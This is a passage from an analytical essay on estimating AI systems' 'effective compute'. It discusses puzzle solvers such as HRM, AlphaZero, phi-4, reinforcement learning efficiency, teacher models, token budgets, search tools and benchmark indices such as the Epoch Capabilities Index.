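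Sapient attributed HRM's performance to its combination of a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. ARC Prize replaced both modules with a standard Transformer of the same size and came within about 5 points of the original score without any tuning. Repeated refinement, in which HRM feeds its predicted grid back into itself and revises it, mattered much more. One round of revision raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight passes instead of one doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from using refinement during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher on its first prediction than a model trained with one.

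The most important finding is that HRM learns the rule for each test puzzle in advance, by training on that puzzle's example pairs. A language model reads these pairs in its prompt, but when HRM answers, it gets only the new grid and an identification number, which it has learned to associate with the puzzle's rule. This isn't cheating, because HRM doesn't see the answers. When ARC Prize removed all the other training puzzles, the score fell only from 41 to 31 per cent, so practice on other puzzles evidently contributed fairly little.

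HRM can therefore attempt only puzzles whose ID numbers it has already seen in training. ARC Prize compares training HRM to writing a small program for each puzzle and storing it in the model's parameters. HRM thus depends heavily on a kind of memory, even though it has almost no world knowledge.

Researchers have found the same dependence in the Tiny Recursive Model, a later and simpler system. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper introducing it won ARC Prize's $50,000 first prize for papers in 2025. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) showed that replacing a puzzle's number with a blank or random one reduced the public version's accuracy to zero. The model reached most of its accuracy at the first step of its repeated processing, so it did much less step-by-step work when answering than its name suggests. Voting among 1,000 predictions for altered versions of each puzzle, such as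 rotated or recoloured grids, raised accuracy by 10.75 points.

Other systems have done better than HRM on both versions of the benchmark. ARC Prize notes that HRM's 32 per cent was not the best score on ARC-AGI-1 even at the time of testing. On ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 contest scored 24.0 per cent, though on a different hidden set of puzzles.

HRM's effective compute on ARC-AGI-1 would depend almost entirely on the reference recipe. Language models made little progress on the benchmark between 2020 and early 2024, even though developers made them vastly larger. If the reference used only pretraining, its curve would be nearly flat and HRM's effective compute would be enormous or undefined. If the reference were a family of reasoning models that could reach 32 per cent, HRM's effective compute would be finite and probably much smaller. Neither figure would predict how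 HRM would do on a logic problem written in words, because HRM can't process text.

### Systems trained by self-play

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. From a board position, it rates the legal moves and estimates who will win. It searches through possible continuations before choosing a move, which is a form of reasoning, and it plays better than any human. But it doesn't process text, so it can't be scored on MATH or SimpleQA.

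Recording AlphaZero's SimpleQA score as zero would be misleading, because AlphaZero has no way to take the test. Even if the zero were valid, it would show at most that AlphaZero's knowledge-equivalent compute is below some level, because many small language models also score close to zero.

Researchers could at least score AlphaZero on chess by asking how much compute a language model trained on text would need to play as well. If no amount was enough, AlphaZero's effective compute would be undefined. Otherwise, it would mostly measure how inefficient ordinary text is for learning chess. The same method would give a pocket calculator a very large effective compute, because a language model without tools needs a lot of training to multiply long numbers reliably.

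The comparison still works within a single game. Hernandez and Brown, whose measurements of image classifiers began this line of research, found that AlphaZero needed about an eighth of the training compute of an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, to reach the same strength at Go. Both programs learned the game in much the same way, so the eightfold gain has a clear meaning, but it is a gain at Go and can't be added to a gain in reading or mathematics.

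### Lopsided general systems and narrow systems

Gpt-oss-20b and phi-4 recall few facts for their reasoning ability, but they can attempt unfamiliar questions on any subject, and researchers can compare their score on each skill with a reference model's. A high score from HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model or AlphaZero applies to only one kind of task. For HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model, which solve puzzles, it applies only to puzzles they have trained on.

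A system could have much less knowledge than phi-4 and still be general. An extreme version of Karpathy's cognitive core might score close to zero on SimpleQA while solving new problems in ordinary language. Its reasoning-equivalent compute would still be measurable, but SimpleQA would give only an upper limit on its knowledge-equivalent compute, because the test could not distinguish it from many small reference models.

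Comparing a system with language models in FLOP is meaningful only if its score on one test indicates how it would do on other problems that need the same skill. Phi-4 meets this condition in mathematics. Abdin and colleagues tested it on the November 2024 American Mathematics Competitions, held after they had finished collecting its training data, and it outscored much larger models. The puzzle solvers don't meet the condition, since they can't attempt even another ARC-AGI puzzle until someone trains them on that puzzle's examples. Researchers could check any unusual system before calculating its effective compute by giving it new problems of the same kind without retraining it.

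## Which compute to count when ability comes from outside pretraining

The multiples for phi-4 in the previous section came from dividing its effective compute by the 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP that Microsoft used to train it. That total excludes the compute used to train and run the language models that wrote much of its training text. According to an article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff, generating this text took compute equal to about 25 per cent of phi-4's pretraining budget. Adding this compute lowers phi-4's compute-equivalent gain on MATH from about 11 to about 9. Also adding the compute that trained GPT-4o, phi-4's teacher, would lower the gain much further. If GPT-4o took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a figure chosen only for illustration, the gain would be about 0.8.

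Phi-4's effective compute on MATH is about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP regardless of which compute we count, because effective compute depends only on the system's score and the reference curve. The compute-equivalent gain also depends on the compute used to make the system, so it changes with what we include.

Reinforcement learning and teacher models mainly make the system's own compute hard to count. Longer thinking and search tools change the score, so they affect both effective compute and the gain.

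### Reinforcement learning

The tenfold gain from reasoning models mentioned earlier comes from an estimate that Anson Ho and Arden Berg published for Epoch AI in August 2025. They compared each reasoning model with the ordinary model it was probably built on. For o1 and GPT-4o, the gain on GPQA Diamond was a factor of about 9. Across the other pairs and tests, the factor ranged from about 1 to 100.

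Ho and Berg partly guessed which models to pair. They assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, and they aren't sure which model OpenAI used as the base for o3. The gains don't follow a simple pattern across tests. OpenAI's models gained more on a mock version of the AIME competition than on the hardest MATH problems, while the Claude models did the opposite. Reasoning hardly helped with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken. About a tenth of the benchmarks with scores for both kinds of model showed essentially no improvement. Ho and Berg didn't calculate a gain for a closed-book test of facts.

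Their estimate also depends heavily on the reference curve. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* finds that, above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77. At that rate, the 29-point difference corresponds to about 260 times as much compute, compared with Ho and Berg's estimate of 9 times. Their curve is much steeper because it uses only OpenAI's GPT models, and the later ones had better training methods as well as more compute. They acknowledge that this could make them underestimate the gain from reasoning.

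For these early models, the compute used for reinforcement learning made little difference to the calculation. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models used less than 20 per cent more training compute than their base models, so counting the extra compute would reduce the gain from 9 to no lower than 7.5. If OpenAI had instead used 10 per cent more compute to pretrain GPT-4o, the 12-point slope suggests that its GPQA score would have risen by only half a point.

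Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* illustrates the saving in dollars. With the new methods, a model given $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier one given $200 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training.

The calculation changes once reinforcement learning becomes a large part of training. According to the 2025 article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff, compute for reinforcement learning was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, counting both cuts the compute-equivalent gain in half.

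Outsiders often can't make this correction. OpenAI said it trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, but The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that Epoch AI takes this figure to cover only the second phase of training. Developers also teach reasoning through ordinary fine-tuning on written examples, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* says it is unclear whether that should count as reasoning compute.

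If researchers use reasoning models as the reference, they need to set a fixed share of compute for reinforcement learning. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP may have very different skills if half of that compute goes to reinforcement learning rather than 1 per cent.

### How much reinforcement learning can teach

A FLOP of reinforcement learning gives a model much less information to learn from than a FLOP of pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates the difference.

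In pretraining, the model receives the correct next token after every prediction. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Late in training, the model can already predict much of the text, so each token provides only about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail tasks, the model writes a long chain of reasoning and then receives at most 1 bit, which is whether it succeeded. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a chain of 10,000 tokens, or a millionth of a bit per token for a task that takes a million. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

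The model gets a full bit of information per attempt only if it succeeds about half the time. At a success rate of 1 per cent, it gets about 0.08 bits on average.

These figures suggest that reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach facts. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies contains about 47 bits. Conveying them through pass-or-fail rewards would take at least 47 attempts, or 470,000 tokens at 10,000 tokens per attempt. A short paragraph contains all 47 bits, although a model may have to train on it a hundred times or more to store them. A developer who moves compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning should therefore expect reasoning to improve more than recall.

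Ord hypothesizes that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they train on but brings fewer improvements elsewhere. He gives the example of DeepMind's early game-playing systems, where training on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another.

Three things limit how far we can extrapolate from Ord's ratio. He points out that it compares upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the limit in either kind of training. Information also varies greatly in usefulness, and learning which approach solves a problem is more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty website comment. Developers can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit per attempt.

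Ord checks his figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. His check assumes that each parameter can store about 30 bits, but Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2. With their figure, GPT-4 could store only about 0.2 bits per token. This 15-fold correction is small relative to a factor of a million but substantial relative to a factor of 1,000.

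Critics of Ord's argument add that developers can reuse what a model discovers through reinforcement learning by training the next model to predict its successful chains of reasoning token by token. This provides far more information per FLOP than reinforcement learning does. DeepSeek did something like this when it trained DeepSeek-V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model, as Ho and Berg note. Critics also object that comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the base model, the rest of the training and the test settings often change too.

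Ord's ratio can't be used to convert reinforcement learning compute into pretraining compute. If a FLOP of reinforcement learning counted as only a thousandth of a FLOP of pretraining, o1's extra training would have counted for almost nothing, yet it came with a large improvement in reasoning.

### Teacher models

The total compute for distillation includes the compute used to train the small student model, train its larger teacher and run the teacher to produce the outputs that the student learns from. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors point out that regulators usually count only the student's training.

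DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training compute. Suppose for simplicity that it had matched BERT exactly and that running the teacher cost nothing. With BERT as the reference, the compute-equivalent gain would depend on how much of the teacher's compute the student has to bear:

| Compute counted | Total (BERT's training = 100) | Compute-equivalent gain |
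|---|---|---|
| Student only | 3 | 33 |
| Student and a tenth of the teacher | 13 | 7.7 |
| Student and all of the teacher | 103 | 0.97 |

Which of these gains to use depends on the question. The first row suits a developer who already has the teacher and wants to know how much compute one more student will take. The second would suit a case where one teacher trains ten students. The last suits someone asking whether a new company could build the student from scratch.

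The same choice arises for text that a teacher model writes, but the boundary is harder to draw. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 learned from practice environments that other models had generated, including the tools, tasks and marking rules. Developers also use models to filter and rewrite training text, and they train reward models to judge answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute include pretraining and post-training but exclude extras such as generating synthetic data.

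Any report of a compute-equivalent gain should therefore list the compute included in the denominator. For a small reasoning model trained by a large one, I would report the gain both with and without the teacher's compute, because the difference could easily be larger than the gain from any new method.

### Thinking time turns a point into a curve

Users can tell many reasoning models how long to think. Such a model's score on a reasoning test varies with its thinking time, so the model has no single effective compute.

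Longer answers account for much of the gain from reasoning models. Ord attributes 6 points of one model's 34-point improvement on the hardest MATH problems to reinforcement learning at a fixed token budget, and the other 28 to chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long. Ho and Berg find a more even split for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with training and longer thinking each contributing about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale (about threefold each if the total gain was tenfold). The estimates may differ partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off, and Ho and Berg credit the resulting improvement to training.

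Let s(x) be a system's score when it uses x tokens per answer, and let R(C, x) be the score of a reference model trained with compute C and given the same number of tokens. The system's effective compute at x tokens is the value E(x) that satisfies:

R(E(x), x) = s(x)

Ho and Berg instead compare a model that thinks at length with reference models that answer almost at once, so their result reflects both better training and more computation per answer. Giving all the models the same token budget would remove any gain from extra thinking that the reference models could use equally well.

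Continuing the invented example from earlier, suppose the reference models always use 1,000 tokens. With more tokens, the new system's reasoning score keeps rising, but its recall score soon stops:

| Tokens per answer | Reasoning score | Recall score | Reasoning-equivalent compute | Knowledge-equivalent compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²² | 32 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 32 | 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²² | 250 |
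| 100,000 | 50 | 32 | 10²⁶ | 4.0 × 10²² | 2,500 |

The system's imbalance grows from 32-fold to 2,500-fold while its parameters stay the same. If the reference models also gained 10 reasoning points from every tenfold increase in tokens, and researchers gave them the same token budgets as the system, its reasoning-equivalent compute would stay at 10²⁴ FLOP at every budget.

A July 2026 note from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, describes several ways to summarise a curve of score against resources used, measured in tokens, money or time. The usual one is the score at a fixed level of resources, which is enough if the curve soon levels off. Another is the resources needed to reach a fixed score. This shows whether newer systems need fewer resources for the same level of ability, and how many fewer, but it has no finite value for a system that never reaches that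 score. It would capture all the progress of newer models if they only did the same work with fewer tokens. METR doubts that this is all they do, because they also reach scores that older models could hardly reach with any amount of resources.

METR also describes measures that compare an AI system with people. One is the amount of time or money a person would have to spend to match the system's score at a fixed expenditure. The calculation has the same form as effective compute, with human effort in place of training compute. It also has the same weakness, since there is no equivalent if people can't match the system's score however much they spend.

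### How much the token budget matters

The effect of a larger token budget varies greatly between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual. The models could submit up to 999 answers to each problem, and the team counted the best one. In half the runs, the models were told whether each answer was right.

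| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the experiment | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
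| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

About 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the test may depend on knowledge that the models lack, but they also mention problems with the automated marking or the test set-up. Missing knowledge can't be the complete explanation, since allowing more than one submission raised the share of answers above a pass mark by 14 percentage points, mostly within three tries. The two software benchmarks already had generous limits, so their small gains don't show that thinking is unhelpful there. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

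On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9 points when they weren't. This feedback comes from outside the model. On a factual question with few plausible answers, a model could use it to find the right one by elimination without having stored the fact. Estimates of knowledge-equivalent compute should therefore use runs without feedback and count only the model's final answer.

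McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of token budgets and comparing models at the same budgets. Effective compute should be reported and compared the same way, because a newer model may have little advantage at 10,000 tokens but a large one at a million.

Inference compute should not simply be added to training compute, because a developer trains a model once but the model uses inference compute for every answer. At two FLOPs per active parameter per token, a 10,000-token answer from gpt-oss-20b takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, so the model would have to give 4 to 8 billion such answers to use as much compute as its training did. This estimate leaves out the compute for attention, the Transformer's method of using earlier tokens, but Prucs and colleagues include it. Part of that compute grows with the square of the length, so very long answers take more compute than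 the formula suggests.

Longer thinking also has limits on reasoning tests. Prucs and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off sooner on easy mathematics than on competition problems. Nearly all the models used more compute on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. The researchers treat the low, medium and high reasoning settings of the gpt-oss models as separate entries, a simple way to report three points on the curve of accuracy against compute.

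### Longer thinking and factual recall

Thinking for longer helps much less with factual recall. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models without search on SimpleQA and two other sets of factual questions. They increased thinking time through the models' settings or, for some open models, by adding "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop.

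For most models, accuracy didn't consistently improve with more reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but gained nothing more at 2,048. The initial gain was partly because the smallest budgets cut their reasoning short.

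Longer thinking often made the models more willing to guess. As gpt-oss-20b's reasoning grew more than eightfold, the share of SimpleQA questions it answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points, and 95 per cent of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one example, it first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then became fairly sure after more reasoning. Longer thinking could therefore lower a model's knowledge-equivalent compute on a score that subtracts points for wrong answers, such as the Omniscience Index.

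Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what thinking can achieve. If a model has no access to outside sources, everything it writes depends on the correct answer only through what it learned in training. However long it thinks, its output can't contain more information about the answer than its parameters do. If there are m equally likely answers and the model holds I bits of information about the right one, then:

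probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

For a birth date in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, log₂ m is about 16. A model that has stored 8 bits about a date can be right at most 56 per cent of the time, regardless of its token budget. The bound is loose for a model that has stored nothing, because it allows about 6 per cent accuracy even though guessing would almost never work.

The proof doesn't rule out gains when a model has stored a fact but can't retrieve it, so Zhao and colleagues' results are compatible with the experiments described earlier, in which turning reasoning on improved recall. *Thinking to Recall* also replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 20.6 per cent without reasoning and 26.2 per cent with this filler. More filler generally helped up to about 2,048 tokens, but performance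 declined at 4,096 and beyond.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* estimates that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts it tested but couldn't reliably recall 25 to 33 per cent without thinking. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data, so the stored share is probably lower for obscure facts. A small model that has stored far fewer facts would have less to gain from thinking.

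Better training might also make thinking more useful for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports that telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step raised its TriviaQA score by 1.1 points, while the same instruction didn't help the tested models on MATH. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning has already taught these models to reason well about mathematics but not about retrieving facts. But thinking stops helping recall once a model has found everything it stored, while reasoning can keep producing intermediate results it never stored.

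### Search tools and weak recall

A search tool gives a model information that its parameters lack, so Zhao and colleagues' limit no longer applies. They tested GPT-5 mini with and without search on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find. With search, thinking for longer raised accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 per cent and cut wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 per cent. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. Search therefore let the model use its reasoning to find facts.

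Fang and colleagues showed on SimpleQA that search can make up for most of a model's weak recall on short factual questions. The BrowseComp-Plus result is less encouraging, since GPT-5 mini still answered only slightly more than half the questions correctly.

Converting an open-book score into training compute can give absurd results. If we extend the straight line through the two Qwen 2.5 models' SimpleQA scores, the 74 per cent that Llama 3.1 8B scored with retrieval corresponds to about 10³⁴ FLOP, or ten billion times the training compute of the smaller Qwen model. The line is useless that far beyond the data, but a better curve wouldn't solve the problem, because the score mostly measures the contents of the database and how well the search works. Almost any competent model could use the same database, so the figure is weak evidence of how Llama was trained.

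Giving the reference models the same search tool as the system being tested makes the comparison fairer. The result then measures how well the system finds and uses information, not how many facts it has stored. Harder research tasks would work better than easy questions, on which even small reference models might score close to the maximum. That would make the curve of score against compute nearly flat and the estimate of effective compute very uncertain.

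One reason to rate the whole system is that people use it with its tools. Epoch AI and its co-authors give the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's models much better at programming by letting them use outside tools and databases. OpenAI's o3 also scores much higher with tools than without. A closed-book score could lead someone worried about misuse to greatly underestimate a model that has a search engine.

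One reason to rate the model alone is that its tools can change after release. A developer can improve the search engine or connect a new database without retraining the model, and users can add their own tools. A rating of the whole system would soon be out of date, and it would credit the model with abilities that come from its tools. Closed-book scores also show what the model can do offline or when a search returns nothing useful.

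Both ratings are useful, but only the closed-book rating measures how much the model itself recalls. Memory tables such as Engram's count toward that rating because the model learns their contents during training. For a small reasoning model designed to look things up, the open-book rating is the better guide to practical ability, provided the developer states which tools and how many tokens the model used.

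## How many numbers it takes to describe capability

A separate compute equivalent for every test would describe a lopsided system accurately, but dozens of figures are hard to use. Researchers have therefore looked for the smallest set of numbers that predicts a model's scores. For ordinary language models, one number predicts them well, and three or four predict them better. These studies include few unusual systems, so it is less clear how many numbers such a system would need.

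### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time. New models soon get nearly every question right, and older models got nearly every question wrong, so models released far apart have few informative scores in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which predicts each score with this formula:

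score = σ(a(q − d))

Here q is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent.

The researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The units are arbitrary, so the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index uses the same method with different units.

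A single capability number per model predicts benchmark scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81 per cent of the variation on average. It also predicts METR's time horizons, which were not used in the fit. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The capability number accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for individual benchmarks with enough data to compare is 62 per cent.

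The largest prediction errors vary by developer. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Several Claude models do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models do better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind concentrate on different skills.

The index is not itself a measure of compute, but the same paper shows how to convert it. Within a model family, capability rises in line with the logarithm of training compute, C:

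q = k log C + b

An increase in capability of Δq is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(Δq/k). The paper estimates the slope k from three generations of Meta's Llama models and gets 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which average 0.168. Capability rises by 1.05 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 520 at the average slope, 190 at the Llama 2 slope and 6,300 at the Llama 3.1 slope. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but have no strong reason to exclude it. Effective compute therefore depends heavily on the reference family, even when everyone accepts a single capability score.

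A lopsided system causes a different problem. Suppose a system scores 80 per cent on a reasoning benchmark and 20 per cent on a recall benchmark, and both benchmarks have a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. The best-fitting capability is 2, which predicts 50 per cent on each benchmark, an error of 30 points both times. If the system also scores 80 per cent on two more reasoning benchmarks with the same difficulty and slope, its best-fitting capability rises to about 2.31. At the average Llama slope, that rise corresponds to a sixfold increase in effective compute, although the system hasn't changed.

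The real index also depends on its mix of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. The paper's collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, which would inflate the score of a model like phi-4. Epoch AI publishes a chart that converts an index value into an expected score on each benchmark, but for such a model the chart would overestimate scores on recall and underestimate scores on reasoning.

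### One factor or several

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single factor, general intelligence, to explain the pattern. AI researchers now look for a similar factor in benchmark scores.

A common tool is principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation. If the first component accounts for nearly all the variation, one number describes each model well.

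In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 base models, which are pretrained but not instruction-tuned, from 21 families. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation and resembled an average of all the tests. The second gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming. The three together accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation.

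Ruan and colleagues cite two 2023 studies that disagree about the number of factors. David Ilić found one, while Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three. The *ADELE technical blog* lists the three as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes the disagreement to studies that don't meet the preconditions of factor analysis, one of which is a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities.

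| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić | Open LLM Leaderboard and GLUE | One factor, 85 per cent of variation |
| Burnell and colleagues | HELM | Three factors, 82 per cent |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models, eight benchmarks | One component, nearly 80 per cent; three, about 97 per cent |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | One component, about half; a second of borderline significance |

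Explaining 80 per cent of the variation still allows large errors on individual skills. The unexplained variation is a quarter as large as the explained part, so a typical error is half (the square root of a quarter) the size of a typical difference in general capability. Ruan's models span about five orders of magnitude of compute. If they were spread evenly over that range and compute explained the whole first component, a typical difference would be about 1.4 orders of magnitude. A typical error would then be 0.7 orders, or a factor of five in effective compute. With three components, the error would fall to a factor of about two. This rough calculation suggests that even ordinary models have noticeably different compute equivalents on different tests.

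Epoch AI examined a second component to see what a single factor misses. This component gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or completes long tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest level of FrontierMath. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude. The five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

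Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the scores of similar models to get a complete table for this analysis. This probably strengthens the first component somewhat, because it assumes that models with similar scores on some tests also have similar scores on others.

There is no closed-book factual quiz, such as SimpleQA, among the eight benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues used or the twelve with the most weight in Epoch AI's first component. MMLU and GPQA require a good deal of knowledge, but they also require reasoning. An analysis can't reveal a separate recall factor if none of its tests isolates recall, so these results are weak evidence of how many numbers it takes to describe a model like phi-4.

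### Why the sample of models matters

Among children aged 2 to 16, taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. This doesn't imply that the tallest adults have the largest vocabularies. Training compute could play the same role as age for language models. It raises both reasoning and recall in models with similar designs, which creates a common factor that might not exist among models with different designs.

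A simple calculation shows how much the sample can matter. Measure each model's reasoning by the logarithm of its reasoning-equivalent compute, and its recall by the logarithm of its knowledge-equivalent compute. Suppose each of these equals the logarithm of the compute used plus a deviation due to the model's design. Let V be the variance of log compute across the sample, U the variance of each deviation, and c the covariance between the two deviations. The correlation between reasoning and recall is then:

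ρ = (V + c)/(V + U)

With two skills, the first component accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation. The lowest possible share is 50 per cent, and a share that low means the skills have no common factor. The numbers below are invented, and the spreads are standard deviations in orders of magnitude.

| Sample | Spread of compute | Spread due to design | Correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
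| Similar designs, many sizes | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 95% |
| Similar designs, similar sizes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Different designs, many sizes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Different designs that trade recall for reasoning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 50% |

The first two samples contain the same kinds of model and differ only in their range of sizes. In the last sample, every gain in reasoning comes with an equal loss of recall, so the common factor disappears even though more compute still improves both skills.

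Real benchmark data show signs of this effect. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. But it warns that correlations tend to be higher when the models cover a wide range of release dates. The data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

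Experiments at fixed compute remove the effect of scale. In the phi-4 team's short training runs, more synthetic text raised the MATH score and lowered the TriviaQA score. A sample of such runs would show a negative correlation between reasoning and recall.

The selection of systems also makes a common factor more likely to appear. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which makes sense statistically but excludes narrow systems. Ruan's analysis couldn't include AlphaZero or HRM because they can't process the questions.

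The samples do contain some variety. Ruan's includes StarCoder and CodeLlama, trained specifically on code, and phi-4's predecessors in the Phi family, trained on synthetic text. A strong first component still emerged. Phi was a clear outlier in how much capability it got from its training compute, but Ruan and colleagues think this is mostly because their compute figure leaves out the compute used to generate its training text.

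Epoch AI describes two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want them all and developers work on them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on programming agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

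I think the contingent explanation is more likely for reasoning and recall, because developers have already moved them in opposite directions. If so, a single index can stay accurate as long as developers pursue every skill together, but then fail for a company that builds a cognitive core.

### Converting scores into Llama 2 compute

Ruan and colleagues also convert several skills into one amount of compute. Instead of choosing the weights themselves, they estimate them from a task that they want to predict. The calculation has three steps:

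1. Calculate each model's scores on the three principal components, S₁, S₂ and S₃, from its benchmark results.
2. Find the weights that best predict performance on the target task across many models. The weighted sum is P = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α, and an S-shaped curve turns P into a score on the task.
3. For the Llama 2 family, fit a line that relates P to training compute, P = w log C + c. Then find the compute at which this line reaches the new model's value of P.

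The third step gives:

log C* = (P − c)/w

Here C* is the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match the new model on that task. It is a measure of effective compute with Llama 2 as the reference recipe.

The weights differ from task to task. AgentBench and AgentBoard both test how well models act as agents, and programming had a large weight in both. AgentBench also drew on general knowledge, and AgentBoard on mathematical reasoning. A model that programs well but knows little would therefore have a different effective compute on each test.

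In the invented example from earlier, the new system's effective compute was 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP with equal weights and 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a weight of 0.8 on reasoning. Ruan's method would produce both figures if one task depended equally on the two skills and another depended mostly on reasoning. For anyone who cares about one particular task, that task determines the weights. The method doesn't provide a single figure for the whole system, so a company that wanted one would have to choose the task.

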